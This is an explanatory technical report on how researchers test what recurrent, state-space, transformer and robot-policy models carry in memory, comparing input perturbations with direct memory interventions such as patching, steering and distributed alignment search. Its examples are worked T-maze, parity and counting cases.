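# Intervening on Memory Instead of Inputs in Recurrent and Sequential Agents

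## What a sequential model remembers and how its memory can be changed

Many machine-learning systems work one step at a time. A language model writes text token by token (a token is a word or part of one), and a robot controller issues a few motor commands, takes a new camera image, and issues the next few. At each step, the system reads a new input. It usually also reads a memory state, such as a vector of numbers or a bank of stored images. The memory state is whatever the model computed at earlier steps and can still read.

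Researchers have two ways to study how the past influences a sequential model. They can change what they show the model and let it compute a different memory state, or they can keep the present input the same and overwrite the memory state directly. Much of the evidence about history-dependent behaviour in agents and language models depends on which of these experiments a researcher ran.

One pair of equations covers recurrent networks, transformers and robot policies alike. Let o(t) be the observation at step t, h(t) the memory state that the model brings into that step, and a(t) the action it takes:

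a(t) = π(o(t), h(t))

h(t+1) = f(h(t), o(t))

The policy π picks the action, and f updates the memory. For a language model, o(t) is the newest token and a(t) is the token the model writes next.

*Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (Sinha and Mahajan, 2024) describes much the same structure in terms of reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the current observation lacks information that matters for choosing the best action. The paper's agent first updates its state with the newest observation, then acts on the state alone. This order makes little mathematical difference, but it matters for experiments. If the state already contains o(t), overwriting the state also overwrites part of the present input, and an experimenter can't tell which of the two changed the action. In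 this report, h(t) therefore covers only the steps before t.

Unrolling the update makes h(t) a function of everything the agent observed and did before step t, which Sinha and Mahajan call the history compression function. With o(t) fixed, the past can affect a(t) only through h(t). If two different pasts compress to the same h(t), the agent will treat them alike from then on, given the same later observations. Sinha and Mahajan's simplest example is frame stacking, in which the agent keeps only its last few observations and actions. Editing the memory is then equivalent to editing the recorded inputs, but this equivalence fails with a learned update, because f may drop, mix or distort what it receives.

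### What plays the part of h

A long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent design from the 1990s, carries two vectors. Pöppel, Prudnikova and colleagues (2024), in *xLSTM*, review the equations. With the hidden vector written as s, to keep it apart from the general h, they are:

c(t) = F(t)·c(t−1) + I(t)·z(t)

s(t) = G(t)·ψ(c(t))

Here c is the cell vector, z is the candidate new content and ψ is a squashing function. The forget gate F, the input gate I and the output gate G take values between 0 and 1. The network computes the gates and z from the current input and the previous hidden vector s. The h in the general form is therefore the pair (c, s). If an experimenter overwrites only s, the old content remains in c, and the output gate can pass it back into s at the next step.

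State-space models such as Mamba also keep a recurrent state, a fixed-size memory that the network rewrites at every step. *Beyond State Capacity* (2026) describes each Mamba block as computing h(t) = A(t)h(t−1) + B(t)x(t), where x(t) is the block's input, and reading out the result through a further matrix C(t). An input-dependent gate makes each step either nearly reset the state or mostly preserve it. Because A, B, C and the gate depend only on x(t), an edit to the state passes through the later A matrices without changing what the block writes, as long as the block's later inputs stay the same. In Mamba-2, as described in *ReplaySSM* (2026), the decay at each step is a single number between 0 and 1; at a constant 0.9, about 12 per cent of an edit would remain after 20 steps. *Mamba-3* (2026) introduces complex-valued transitions, which can rotate an edit as well as shrink it. In an LSTM,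 by contrast, an edit alters the gates and therefore what the network stores next. Mamba blocks also run a short convolution over the most recent inputs, so a complete copy of the memory has to include those inputs.

A transformer's memory grows with each token, because every layer computes a key and a value vector for the token and stores them in the KV cache. In an operation called attention, the layer compares the current token's query vector with all the stored keys, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted sum of the values. Oren, Hassid and colleagues (2024) show in *Transformers are Multi-State RNNs* that a transformer fits the recurrent equation if the cache is treated as the hidden state, with an update that appends one row per token.

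*Mambalaya* (2026) contrasts Mamba's "compressed summary" with the cache as an uncompressed record of every token. The cache has separate entries for each earlier token, so a researcher can replace the entries for one word. A state-space model's state has no such entries. *Asymmetric Virtual Memory Paging for Hybrid Mamba-Transformer Inference* (2026) treats this as an engineering problem, because the system has nothing to evict when space runs short. "Uncompressed" slightly overstates how well the cache keeps tokens separate. Above the first layer, a token's entries already include information from earlier tokens, so information about a single word can spread over many positions.

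Transformers have another internal vector that is easy to mistake for memory. The residual stream is the vector at one token position that each layer reads from and adds to. In ordinary decoding the model discards it once it has processed the token. What survives comes from it by a fixed rule. If r(p) is the normalised residual vector at position p on entry to a layer, then

key(p) = R(p)[r(p)W_K]

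value(p) = r(p)W_V

where W_K and W_V are fixed weight matrices and R(p) is a rotation that depends only on the position. Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, conclude that the cache is entirely redundant. Six models of 135 million to 4 billion parameters wrote the same 30 tokens whether they used the cache or recomputed everything from scratch. That result follows from the architecture, and "redundant" is a strong word for it: a model still has to carry the keys and values or else something from which it can recompute them. (In layers that attend only to a sliding window of recent tokens, rebuilding the keys also requires the position within the window.)

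An experimenter can use the rule to predict what an edit to the residual stream will affect. Overwriting r at an earlier position changes the keys and values that the model computes from that layer upwards, and so changes the memory. An edit at the current position changes the present computation, and changes memory only for later steps, which read the current token's keys and values.

Some robot policies add an explicit memory bank. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *MemoryVLA*, built one for a vision-language-action model, which turns a camera image and a written instruction into movements. Their motivating case is a button-pushing task in which the scene looks almost the same before and after the push. The bank stores two kinds of entry: sets of 256 vectors with visual detail, and single vectors that summarise the scene and the instruction. At each step the current vectors query the bank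 by attention, and a learned gate g blends the result with the present:

blended = g·retrieved + (1−g)·current

The blended vectors go both to the component that generates the next 16 actions and into the bank. When the bank is full, the policy averages the two most similar neighbouring entries. A stored "frame" is therefore already a mix of the present and older memory. Where g is close to 0, the bank can hold anything without affecting the action. *MemoryVLA++* (2026) keeps the bank and adds a model that predicts future states.

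### Changing the input and changing the memory

An input perturbation changes what the model receives, now or at an earlier step, and the model computes its own memory state from that. A memory intervention overwrites part or all of h(t), the value the compression function produces from the input history, while keeping o(t) fixed. Input experiments fall under what *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) calls behavioural methods, which treat the model as a black box. They work on systems whose internals outsiders cannot inspect, but they do not show what the model carried forward or where.

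To hold the present fixed when testing robot policies, Zhang, Xiang and Chen (2026), in *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It*, check that every input outside the memory matches between two queries. These inputs are the raw and encoded images, the joint readings, the instruction, the most recent actions, the controller's state and the clocks. They also give both queries the same random seed, because a policy that draws its actions at random could act differently on identical memories.

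The crudest memory intervention is ablation, in which the experimenter sets part of the memory to zero, or to its average over many runs, and checks what stops working. Activation patching is more selective, replacing part of the memory with the values from the same part in another run. If the two runs differ only in one cue, the patch changes only what depends on that cue. A transplant copies the whole memory state from a donor run to a recipient run.

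A steering vector is a direction added to a model's activations to push it towards a concept or behaviour. Adding one to a recurrent state is plainly a memory intervention. In a transformer, whether it changes memory depends on where it is added. In *Bottlenecked Transformers*, Oomerjee, Fountas and colleagues (2025) distinguish methods that modify the current hidden vector from methods that transform the cache, and they place activation steering in the first group, reasoning that it leaves the cache unchanged. This is exactly true of an edit after the last layer, but steering in a middle layer also changes the keys and values that the current token writes in the layers above, which later tokens will read.

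Researchers can also leave a transformer's cache intact and block access to parts of it. They set the attention scores for chosen past positions to minus infinity, which gives those positions a weight of zero. Deleting the entries has a similar effect on later steps. Oren and colleagues did this to save computer memory, dropping the entry with the lowest attention score at each step. With an eighth of the cache left, the models' perplexity, a measure of how poorly they predict text, stayed within 0.4 points of its value with the full cache. So on average, much of a cache makes little difference to prediction. But answering questions about details in long papers required half the cache, and an average over ordinary text would not reveal the one old entry an answer depends on.

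A probe, by contrast, is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read a variable from recorded activations, without intervening on the model. If it succeeds on runs outside its training data, the activations contain the information in a form the classifier can extract. The policy may still not use that information, and there is a reason to expect this in transformers. Oomerjee and colleagues argue that training on next-token prediction encourages caches to preserve details of the past that are not needed for the future sequence. A probe on such a cache should therefore succeed for many variables that are irrelevant to the next action. Failure is not conclusive either, since a simple classifier may miss information that the network stores in a more complicated code.

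### A cue, a corridor and a junction

The T-maze is a classic test of memory, which *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) credits to Bakker (2001). In the first cell, the agent observes a cue that shows which side the reward is on. It then walks down a corridor where observations no longer reveal the cue and reaches a junction that looks the same whatever the cue was. According to *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability* (2026), an agent with R possible cues must carry log₂R bits down the corridor. For a one-bit cue, the trained networks that met the study's criterion carried between 1 and 1.5 bits to the junction and none beyond it.

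Suppose a recurrent agent has a memory state of 64 numbers and a corridor of ten cells. All the figures that follow are invented. The left-minus-right score is the network's raw score for turning left minus its raw score for turning right, so the agent turns left when the result is positive. In the clean run the cue is "left" and the score at the junction is +4. In the corrupted run the cue is "right" and the score is −3. A researcher replays the corrupted run and, at the junction, overwrites eight of the 64 numbers, group A, with their values from the clean run. The score rises to +2.6. The normalised effect expresses this as a share of the distance between the two unpatched runs:

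(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2.6 + 3) / (4 + 3) = 0.8

The same test on two other groups of eight might give the remaining rows.

| Run | Cue | Values copied from the clean run | Left-minus-right score | Normalised effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | left | none | +4.0 | 1 |
| Corrupted | right | none | −3.0 | 0 |
| Patched | right | group A | +2.6 | 0.80 |
| Patched | right | group B | −2.8 | 0.03 |
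| Patched | right | group C | +5.4 | 1.20 |

A value near 0, as for group B, means copying this part alone barely changes the choice, even if a probe can read the cue from it. A value near 1 means the part restores nearly all of the clean preference. Group C overshoots, perhaps because other numbers weakened the leftward preference in the clean run but don't in the corrupted run. Or perhaps the mixture of two memories is a state the agent would never form, which can make any patch misleading.

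Intermediate values can also mislead. If a patch only erased the cue, the score would go to 0 and the normalised effect would be 3/7, or 0.43, even though the patch had supplied no information about "left". Checking whether the raw score for left itself rose helps distinguish erasing the cue from supplying that information. The turn also flips at exactly 0.43, so a researcher who counted only correct turns would record no effect below that value and full success above it.

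If the 64 numbers are everything the agent carries, copying all of them would give exactly 1, whatever goes on inside the network. The action depends on o(t) and h(t), and both would now match the clean run. So when the observation is identical, a full transplant mainly tests whether the 64 numbers are the agent's whole memory. To find out where the cue is stored, the researcher has to copy only some of the numbers.

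All three patches in the table test sufficiency, meaning whether restoring part of the clean memory in the corrupted run is enough to restore the choice. To test necessity, the researcher copies corrupted values into the clean run and checks whether the choice survives. If overwriting group A this way lowers the score only from +4 to +3.3, the agent can do without group A, even though restoring it was nearly enough to turn the agent left. The most likely reason is that the state holds a second copy of the cue elsewhere. A group can also be necessary but not sufficient. If the agent turns left only when two groups agree, restoring either one alone does not restore the choice, while corrupting either one changes it. A researcher who ran only the sufficiency test would then dismiss both groups.

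The timing of a patch also affects what it tests. A patch at the junction tests what the policy reads, while one halfway down the corridor also tests whether f carries the edited value onward. In *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning*, Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026) chain many corridors together and give a new cue at the start of each, so the agent must replace the old one. In this task, editing the stored cue just before a new one arrives should have no effect, so it would be a useful control.

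In a transformer agent, the cue may be stored in more than the cache entries for the cell where it appeared. By the time the agent reaches the junction, ten corridor positions have been able to attend to that cell and may hold the cue in their own keys and values. Patching only the cue cell's entries at the junction could therefore score near 0 even if the agent's choice depends entirely on the cue.

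## What changing the input can and cannot show about memory

Showing the agent a different cue avoids this problem, because the agent then recomputes every part of its memory that depends on the cue. The researcher does not need to know where the copies are. According to an old mathematical argument, such experiments can also, in principle, settle every question about how a finite machine behaves.

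### How much input and output determine

In a task that consists of accepting some strings of symbols and rejecting others, two input histories are equivalent if, whatever symbols follow, the resulting strings are either both accepted or both rejected. In 1957 John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved that a finite machine can do the task if and only if the possible histories fall into a finite number of equivalence classes. The smallest such machine has one state per class, so a researcher can work out how much memory a task needs without looking inside any machine that performs it. For example, reporting whether a string contains an odd number of 1s needs two states, because two histories are equivalent exactly when their counts of 1s are both odd or both even.

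Edward F. Moore had studied the experimenter's side of the problem a year earlier, in "Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines" (1956). He imagined someone who can feed symbols to a sealed machine and watch what comes out. The machine has n states, each with a fixed output, and the current state and the input together determine the next state. If two states can be told apart at all, an experiment with at most n−1 inputs can do it. If every pair of states can be told apart, some experiment of n(n−1)/2 inputs reveals which state the machine has ended up in. An experimenter who knows n in advance can identify the machine, provided it has no duplicate states and can get from any state to any other. The last condition is unnecessary if the experimenter can reset the machine. Two machines with at most n states that differ on any input sequence must differ on one shorter than 2n, so trying all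 of those shorter sequences is enough to identify the machine.

A single run without resets may not reveal which state a machine started in. *Automata* restates Moore's example, a machine with four states. States 1, 2 and 3 output 0, and state 4 outputs 1. Input 0 takes state 1 to state 4 and state 2 to state 1, while input 1 takes both of them to state 3. On either input, state 3 leads to 4 and state 4 leads to 2. For each pair of states, some experiment can tell them apart, but no single experiment can establish that the machine started in state 1. If the first input is 0, states 1 and 3 both lead to state 4, and no later input can distinguish them. If it is 1, states 1 and 2 both lead to state 3, with the same result. The experimenter has to try both first inputs from the same starting state. This is easy with software agents, because a researcher can restore a saved copy as often as necessary.

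Moore's other negative result, which is harder to get around, is that for any finite set of experiments on a machine, other machines would have given the same results but behave differently in some experiment nobody ran. A researcher who knows n can rule these machines out, but only by running all the tests that n requires. The T-maze agent, whose memory holds 64 numbers of 16 bits each, has 2^1024 possible memory states, a 309-digit number. No one can run every test on a machine of that size, so researchers run only a sample.

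Sampling can still reveal a lot. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen et al., 2024) turns the Myhill–Nerode idea into two tests for models that generate sequences. The compression test takes two histories that lead to the same true state and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes two histories that lead to different states and checks whether the model allows the continuations that are valid after one but not the other. Checking only whether each next step is valid is a poor substitute for these tests. In a version of Connect Four with 1,000 rows, played until the board is full, a model that ignores the board and picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions.

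The researchers then trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The model trained on shortest routes nearly always chose a legal next turn, and a probe identified the current intersection from its activations with 91 per cent accuracy. But it scored 0.10 out of 1 on the compression test, because it usually allowed different continuations after two different routes to the same intersection, even when the destination was the same. It was also fragile. When the researchers gave each turn a 1 per cent chance of being replaced with the legal turn the model ranked lowest, the share of valid routes fell from 99 to 66 per cent. With a 10 per cent chance, it fell to 6 per cent.

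This is good evidence about memory, and Vafa and colleagues obtained it without touching an activation. The model appears to carry forward differences between routes that the map gives no reason to keep, and those differences affect what it writes. The probe result on its own would have suggested a model that knew where it was. (Two routes can end in different turns, so some of the effect may come from the newest token and not from memory.)

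Which histories count as equivalent also depends on the tests available. *The Myhill–Nerode Theorem for Bounded Interaction* (Nixon, 2026) asks which histories of an environment a limited agent needs to tell apart. Its tests are small controllers, with at most m internal states, that act for up to T steps. Two histories are equivalent if the later observations have the same probabilities under every controller in a chosen family. Each family gives a unique smallest set of classes, and a richer family can split them further. For instance, a one-state controller with a clock can listen at one step and open a door at the next, while one without a clock has to follow the same rule at both steps. A researcher testing an agent is in a similar position with the roles reversed, because inputs they haven't tried might still reveal a difference between two histories that seem equivalent.

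### Pushing an agent to the other wall

In *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021) changed the environment to test whether an agent relied on internal memory. Their T-maze has a wide corridor, and the agent sees only the tiles next to it. Grass at the start means the reward is on the left, and sand means it is on the right. They tested two agents, one with an LSTM layer and the other a convolutional network with no memory.

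Both agents reached the correct end in at least 97 per cent of ordinary runs. The agent without memory could do so by moving towards one side as soon as it saw the cue and then following the wall, so its position in the corridor served as an external memory. An observer who saw only ordinary runs could easily have concluded that both agents remembered the cue.

To separate them, the researchers let each agent see the cue and walk most of the way, then pushed the agent to the opposite wall. The LSTM agent still reached the correct end 99.6 per cent of the time after either cue. The other agent did so in 10.7 per cent of runs after grass and 0.4 per cent after sand.

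The push makes the present observation point to the wrong answer, so an agent that recovers must be using information it carried internally. Déletang and colleagues note that researchers can also intervene directly on an agent's internal state, but they manipulate only the environment and the agent's behaviour, which was enough for their question. The second agent's architecture had already ruled out internal memory. Otherwise, a failure would have been harder to interpret, because an agent might remember the cue and still give more weight to the nearest wall.

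It is less clear what the LSTM agent remembered. It may have stored the type of floor, the side it first walked towards, or a decision to turn left. Pushing the agent immediately after the cue, before it had moved sideways, would help to show whether it stored the floor type or its first movement. It is harder to distinguish the floor type from the decision, because if the network settles on a turn as soon as it sees the cue, the two stored variables agree in every run, no matter when the agent is pushed.

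### Two machines that report parity

Sometimes changing the input cannot reveal what a machine stores, even with unlimited trials. Two machines could each read one bit at a time and report whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. The one-bit machine stores only the current parity and flips it whenever it reads a 1. The list machine stores every earlier bit, appends each new bit, and recounts the 1s. Both machines give the same reports for every input sequence, so Moore's experimenter could never tell them apart.

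Suppose both machines have read 1, 0, 1 and the current input is 1. A donor run has read 1, 1, 0, which has the same parity but a different last bit. The researcher copies only the newest stored item from the donor into the recipient. This item is the last bit of the list in the list machine and the parity in the one-bit machine, which stores nothing else.

| Run, with present input 1 | One-bit machine's memory | Its report | List machine's memory | Its report |
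|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient, unedited | even | odd | 1, 0, 1 | odd |
| Donor, unedited | even | odd | 1, 1, 0 | odd |
| Recipient with the donor's newest item | even | odd | 1, 0, 0 | even |

Only the list machine changes its report, and this result depends on the choice of donor. If the researcher had flipped the newest stored item instead, both machines would have changed their reports, since flipping the parity also changes the answer. Transplanting the donor's whole memory would have changed neither report. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) reports an experimental version of this contrast in small trained networks, which the next section discusses.

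A third machine could store both the full list and the running parity but use only the parity for its report. A probe would recover every earlier bit from its memory, yet copying in the donor's last bit would not change its report, just as with the one-bit machine. The intervention therefore distinguishes machines by the information they use, which may be much less than they store.

Someone who only wants to predict the reports of these two ideal machines can ignore a difference that no input can reveal. But a real list has limited room. If it holds 1,000 bits and drops the oldest, the two machines can disagree as soon as it drops a 1. Tests on sequences of up to 1,000 bits would never show this, but a researcher who knew that the machine recounts a list would expect it. The difference also matters to anyone who wants to correct or monitor the memory, because correcting the last stored bit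 works in the machine that keeps a list, while the other has no list to correct.

### What else a changed observation changes

Most experiments on trained networks start without a list of the variables that the network might store. Changing one past observation alters many of these candidates at once. If the last bit of 1, 0, 1 becomes 0, the parity changes, but so do the number of 1s, the newest item and the time since the last 1. If the network's output also changes, any of these could be the cause.

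Researchers can isolate some variables by choosing input histories more carefully. The donor and recipient above, 1, 1, 0 and 1, 0, 1, have the same parity and the same number of 1s, so comparing them isolates the order of the bits. Parity is harder to isolate, because adding two 1s changes the number of 1s without changing the parity, but no input changes the parity without changing the number. If a network stores both, only an intervention on its memory can change the parity alone. However, the network then holds a combination, such as "two 1s, odd", that no input could have produced.

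Closed loops add another difficulty because the agent's actions affect what it observes later. Changing an early observation may change the agent's next action and, through it, later observations. By the step t that the researcher is studying, both the observation o(t) and the memory h(t) may differ from the original run. The original action is π(o(t), h(t)), and the action after the change is π(o′(t), h′(t)). To learn what the memory contributed, the researcher needs π(o(t), h′(t)), the action given the original observation and the changed memory, which the changed run doesn't supply.

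Zhang, Luo and Baltieri (2026), in *Compositional Behavioral Semantics for State Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, model the environment as a probabilistic Moore machine whose inputs are the agent's actions. Once the agent is connected to the environment, the combined system has no inputs left, so an experimenter has to intervene somewhere inside the loop between them.

One way to keep o(t) fixed is to replay the original observations after the changed one, whatever the agent does. But the agent may turn left and then receive the view from the right-hand corridor. A recurrent network can store this mismatch, so the replay removes one influence on memory but adds another. A second way is to move the agent physically, as in the wall experiment, which corrects its position but not everything else that may have changed on the way. A third is to look for different histories that naturally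 lead to the same present. Zhang, Xiang and Chen take this approach in their matched-history robot test, which a later section describes.

### The same present and a different correct action

Matched histories also give a precise meaning to the claim that a task depends on the past. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Enhancing Skill-Level Memory for Partially Observable Robotic Manipulation*, define it for robot tasks. With H and H′ for two histories under the same instruction, and π* for the best policy, a task is history-dependent if some pair satisfies

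d(o(t), o′(t)) ≤ ε and π*(H) ≠ π*(H′)

where d measures how different the two present observations look and ε is a small tolerance. In words, the robot sees practically the same thing but should do something different. Length does not make a task history-dependent, and neither does hiding an object from view. A robot told to press a button twice meets the condition, provided the scene looks the same after the first press as after the second.

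The condition concerns the task, and an agent's behavior may or may not match it. To show that an agent depends on its past, a researcher needs two histories after which the agent acts differently on the same present input. An agent may do this where the task gives it no reason to, as the Manhattan model seems to have done. It may also succeed at a history-dependent task without remembering much. Shi and colleagues built a benchmark of 15 tasks around their definition. SAM2Act, a policy they list apart from the memory-based methods, succeeded 42.7 per cent of the time on these tasks, and a version with a memory bank succeeded 51.2 per cent of the time. On one of the recall tasks, the version without the bank succeeded in every trial. A high success rate on a memory benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a policy uses memory, since a fixed habit may happen to suit the task, or the scene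 may retain a trace of what happened.

The tolerance ε allows such traces. Two camera images can look the same to a person even though the arm's position differs by a few millimetres. A trained policy can use that difference, just as the agent without memory in the wide corridor used its position. The present inputs should therefore be identical when the claim is about the agent's internal memory.

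The evidence a researcher needs depends on the claim. Running the agent in a given range of situations is the most direct evidence of how it will act in them, and no knowledge of its internals can replace that. Changing past inputs is enough to show that the past affects the present action, as long as the present inputs and the random seed match across runs. Only the claim that a particular stored variable carries this influence generally requires intervening on memory. Frame stacking is an exception, because editing the recorded inputs also edits the memory.

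A memory intervention doesn't automatically settle that claim either. Overwriting eight numbers in a recurrent state may replace the cue, the planned turn and the step count at once, so the researcher still has to choose donors that separate these possibilities, as the donor with matching parity did.

### Agents whose history is text

A language-model agent reads a transcript of its instructions, its earlier actions and their results. Editing any line of this transcript is an input perturbation, even though it feels like editing the agent's memory. Suppose an early line reports that a file is missing, and a researcher changes "missing" to "present". The model then recomputes its cache from that word onwards. Overwriting only the cache entries at that word would instead leave the later entries as they were computed from the original text.

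Editing text makes it easier to hold the present fixed, because the researcher can leave every later line unchanged and ask only for the next action. However, those lines may show the agent searching for a file that, according to the edited transcript, was there all along, and the model may react to this inconsistency. A careful text edit is still good evidence that an earlier error message changed the agent's next action. It can't show whether the model had also formed a plan it never wrote down, or which part of the cache would hold such a plan.

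Aghzal, Geva and colleagues argue in *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Agents* that the usual tools for studying a model's internals are inadequate for trajectory-level failures, in which each output looks reasonable but the agent has chosen a bad course over several steps. They distinguish these from surface-level failures, such as a missing bracket in a command. Activation patching works best when a few components in a single pass through the model cause the error, and when two prompts differ in only one respect. But an agent's context grows at every step, and websites change for reasons unrelated to the model. A failure may also become visible long after the decision that caused it.

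Aghzal and colleagues studied a web agent built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with 7 billion parameters. The agent had to choose each action from a list of those available on the page. In 32.6 per cent of 2,071 actions, it instead produced one that was not on the list, often an attempt to use a search box that did not exist. To create matched pairs, the researchers took valid cases and removed the chosen action from the list. The agent then invented an action in only 38 per cent of cases and picked another valid action in the rest. The closed-loop confound also appeared in this realistic setting, as the pages the two runs reached had little in common after a single step.

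Internal interventions had mixed results. The best combination of strengthened attention and weakened feed-forward layers (the layers that process each token position separately) corrected 8.9 per cent of the invented actions and spoiled 2.4 per cent of the valid ones. A steering vector taken from a probe corrected 85 per cent and spoiled 7 per cent. But when the researchers presented the same actions in a different format, the correction rate fell to 58 per cent, so the vector evidently depended partly on the layout of the page description.

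The argument for trajectory-level failures is more persuasive than the evidence from these experiments. A probe could predict an invented action fairly well before the model had written its first token (an AUC of 0.80, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Aghzal and colleagues take this as a sign that the error forms before it appears, perhaps under the influence of earlier steps. But by then the model has already read the current page and its list of actions, so the error could have arisen entirely within the current step. Testing whether earlier steps contribute would require keeping the current page fixed and replacing only what the model carries over from earlier pages.

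When a transformer reads a transcript, a single pass covers all the earlier steps, and a researcher can patch the entries for any of them. The pass doesn't include how the website would have responded if the agent had acted differently. Patching an early step and generating one action can therefore test whether that step affects the present choice, but testing a failure that builds up through new pages requires running the patched agent onwards in its environment.

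Aghzal and colleagues also argue that behavioural tests are necessary but not enough to make agents reliable, because they show when an agent fails without explaining why, and may miss rare failures. The concern about rare failures is a version of Moore's point that any finite set of tests is compatible with different behaviour outside those tests. Intervening on memory has the same limit, because it also tests only a finite number of runs. But it can suggest which inputs to try next. For example, the list machine's limited room suggests trying a sequence of 1,001 bits.

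## Small networks that count and copy

Editing a memory gives the clearest results when the researcher knows how the model should behave afterwards. An early case came from English grammar, where a present-tense verb has to agree with its subject, as in "the dog chases the cat", however many words separate them. A language model that reads one word at a time therefore has to keep in memory whether the subject was singular or plural, even when nouns of the opposite number come in between.

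Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, studied an LSTM language model with two layers of 650 units. They trained probes to predict whether the verb should be singular or plural from the model's hidden and cell vectors. In sentences where the model went on to prefer the wrong verb form, the probes were already less accurate at the subject, before any misleading noun had appeared. The researchers therefore paused the model just after the subject and compared the probes' predictions with the right answer. They then moved both vectors in each layer a small step in the direction that reduced the probe's error E:

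h′ = h − 0.5·∂E/∂h

The model read the rest of the sentence with this altered memory. It gave the correct verb form the higher probability in 85.4 per cent of 41 natural sentences, up from 78.1 per cent, and in 75.6 per cent of 369 nonsense versions, which keep the grammar but swap in random words, up from 70.7 per cent. The gain on natural sentences is only three more correct answers, so most of the evidence comes from the 18 more on the nonsense ones. The model's general ability to predict text barely changed.

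The edit's effects also lasted, as probes at later words remained more accurate than before. The LSTM's gates changed too, although the researchers had not edited them. The edit gives better evidence than the probes alone, because it showed that the model's choice of verb depended on the direction the probes had found. It isn't a way to fix the model's grammar, since the researchers had to supply the right answer for every sentence. A random step of the same size would have been a useful control.

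A researcher who nudges a network towards "plural" can predict only that the plural verb will become more likely, but in a counting task the researcher can predict exactly how many more symbols the network should write.

### Moving a count from one run to another

*Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* uses such a task. The network reads between 1 and 20 demonstration tokens, then a trigger token, and has to write the same number of response tokens followed by an end token. No token names a number. One version has three kinds of demonstration token and a separate response token. In another, called Same-Object, a single token serves as both. The researchers trained LSTMs, transformers and GRUs (gated recurrent units, which are related to LSTMs but have one state vector instead of two). They kept the quantities 4, 9, 14 and 17 out of training to check that the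 networks could generalise.

At least three programs could solve the task. The table shows the information each would be using after three demonstration tokens, the trigger, and one response.

| Program | Variables at this point | Stops when |
|---|---|---|
| Up-Down | count 2, phase "response" | the count returns to 0 |
| Up-Up | demonstration count 3, response count 1, phase "response" | the two counts are equal |
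| Context-summing | +1, +1, +1, −1, one value per token | the values add up to 0 |

Like the two parity machines, these programs give the same answers on every input, so the researchers had to intervene on memory to tell them apart. Suppose the recipient has read one demonstration token and the trigger, and has written one response, so it should now stop. The donor has read three demonstration tokens. If the network runs the Up-Down program, copying only the donor's count should make the recipient write three more responses before stopping. Copying only the phase should make the recipient behave as if it were still in the demonstration, with a count of 0. If the network runs the Up-Up program, copying the demonstration count should produce two more responses, because the recipient has already written one of the three.

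To run this test, the researcher has to find the count in the state vector. It need not sit in any particular neuron, as a small example from Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, makes clear. Their network takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only if both are 1. It computes two hidden numbers by rotating the inputs 20 degrees:

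n₁ = 0.94·x₁ − 0.34·x₂

n₂ = 0.34·x₁ + 0.94·x₂

It answers "true" if n₁ + n₂ exceeds 1.8, which is correct for every input. Suppose the recipient reads (0, 1) and the donor reads (1, 1). Copying the donor's first input should change the recipient's answer to "true". But copying n₁ gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the answer stays "false", because each hidden number mixes both inputs. If the researcher first rotates both hidden vectors back by 20 degrees, copies the first coordinate and then undoes the rotation, the sum is 1.88 and the answer changes to "true".

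In a trained network nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Geiger and colleagues' method, distributed alignment search (DAS), learns it:

h_new = Qᵀ[(1 − D)·Q·h_recipient + D·Q·h_donor]

Here Q is the rotation, and D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each exchanged coordinate and a 0 for the rest. The network's weights stay frozen while gradient descent adjusts Q until the network's output after an exchange matches what the candidate program would write if its variable had taken the donor's value. The score is the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of new exchanges after which the output matches the program's. In the counting study, a trial failed if any token in the rest of the sequence was wrong. The researchers trained each rotation on 10,000 exchanges and usually exchanged 16 or 64 coordinates. For LSTMs, they joined the hidden and cell vectors into one state.

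The next table gives the accuracy for the count in the Up-Down program and the demonstration count in the Up-Up program. The last two columns give results for a more flexible linear map used in place of the rotation. This map can also stretch and skew the space.

| Network and task | Rotation, Up-Down | Rotation, Up-Up | Linear map, Up-Down | Linear map, Up-Up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU, three kinds of demonstration token | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
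| LSTM, three kinds of demonstration token | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| GRU, Same-Object | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| LSTM, Same-Object | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

With three kinds of demonstration token, the GRUs and LSTMs both clearly behave as though they keep a single count that goes up and then down. A researcher can move that count from one run to another without disturbing the phase. The phase scored 0.94 in the GRUs and 0.99 in the LSTMs.

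The Same-Object GRUs are harder to interpret. They solve the task as well as the others, but no rotation isolates their count. A linear map isolates it with almost perfect accuracy, but works nearly as well for the Up-Up program. This is probably because the Up-Down count equals the demonstration count minus the response count, so a linear map can build one program's variable from the other's. The high scores therefore show that a researcher can control these GRUs through a count, but are much weaker evidence of which program they run. A plot of one such GRU's states suggests a different method. At the trigger, the state jumps back to the start of a parallel line, then moves along it in the same direction as before, at a speed that depends on the number of demonstration tokens. The researchers wrote a program that works this way, but it reached only 0.58 with a rotation.

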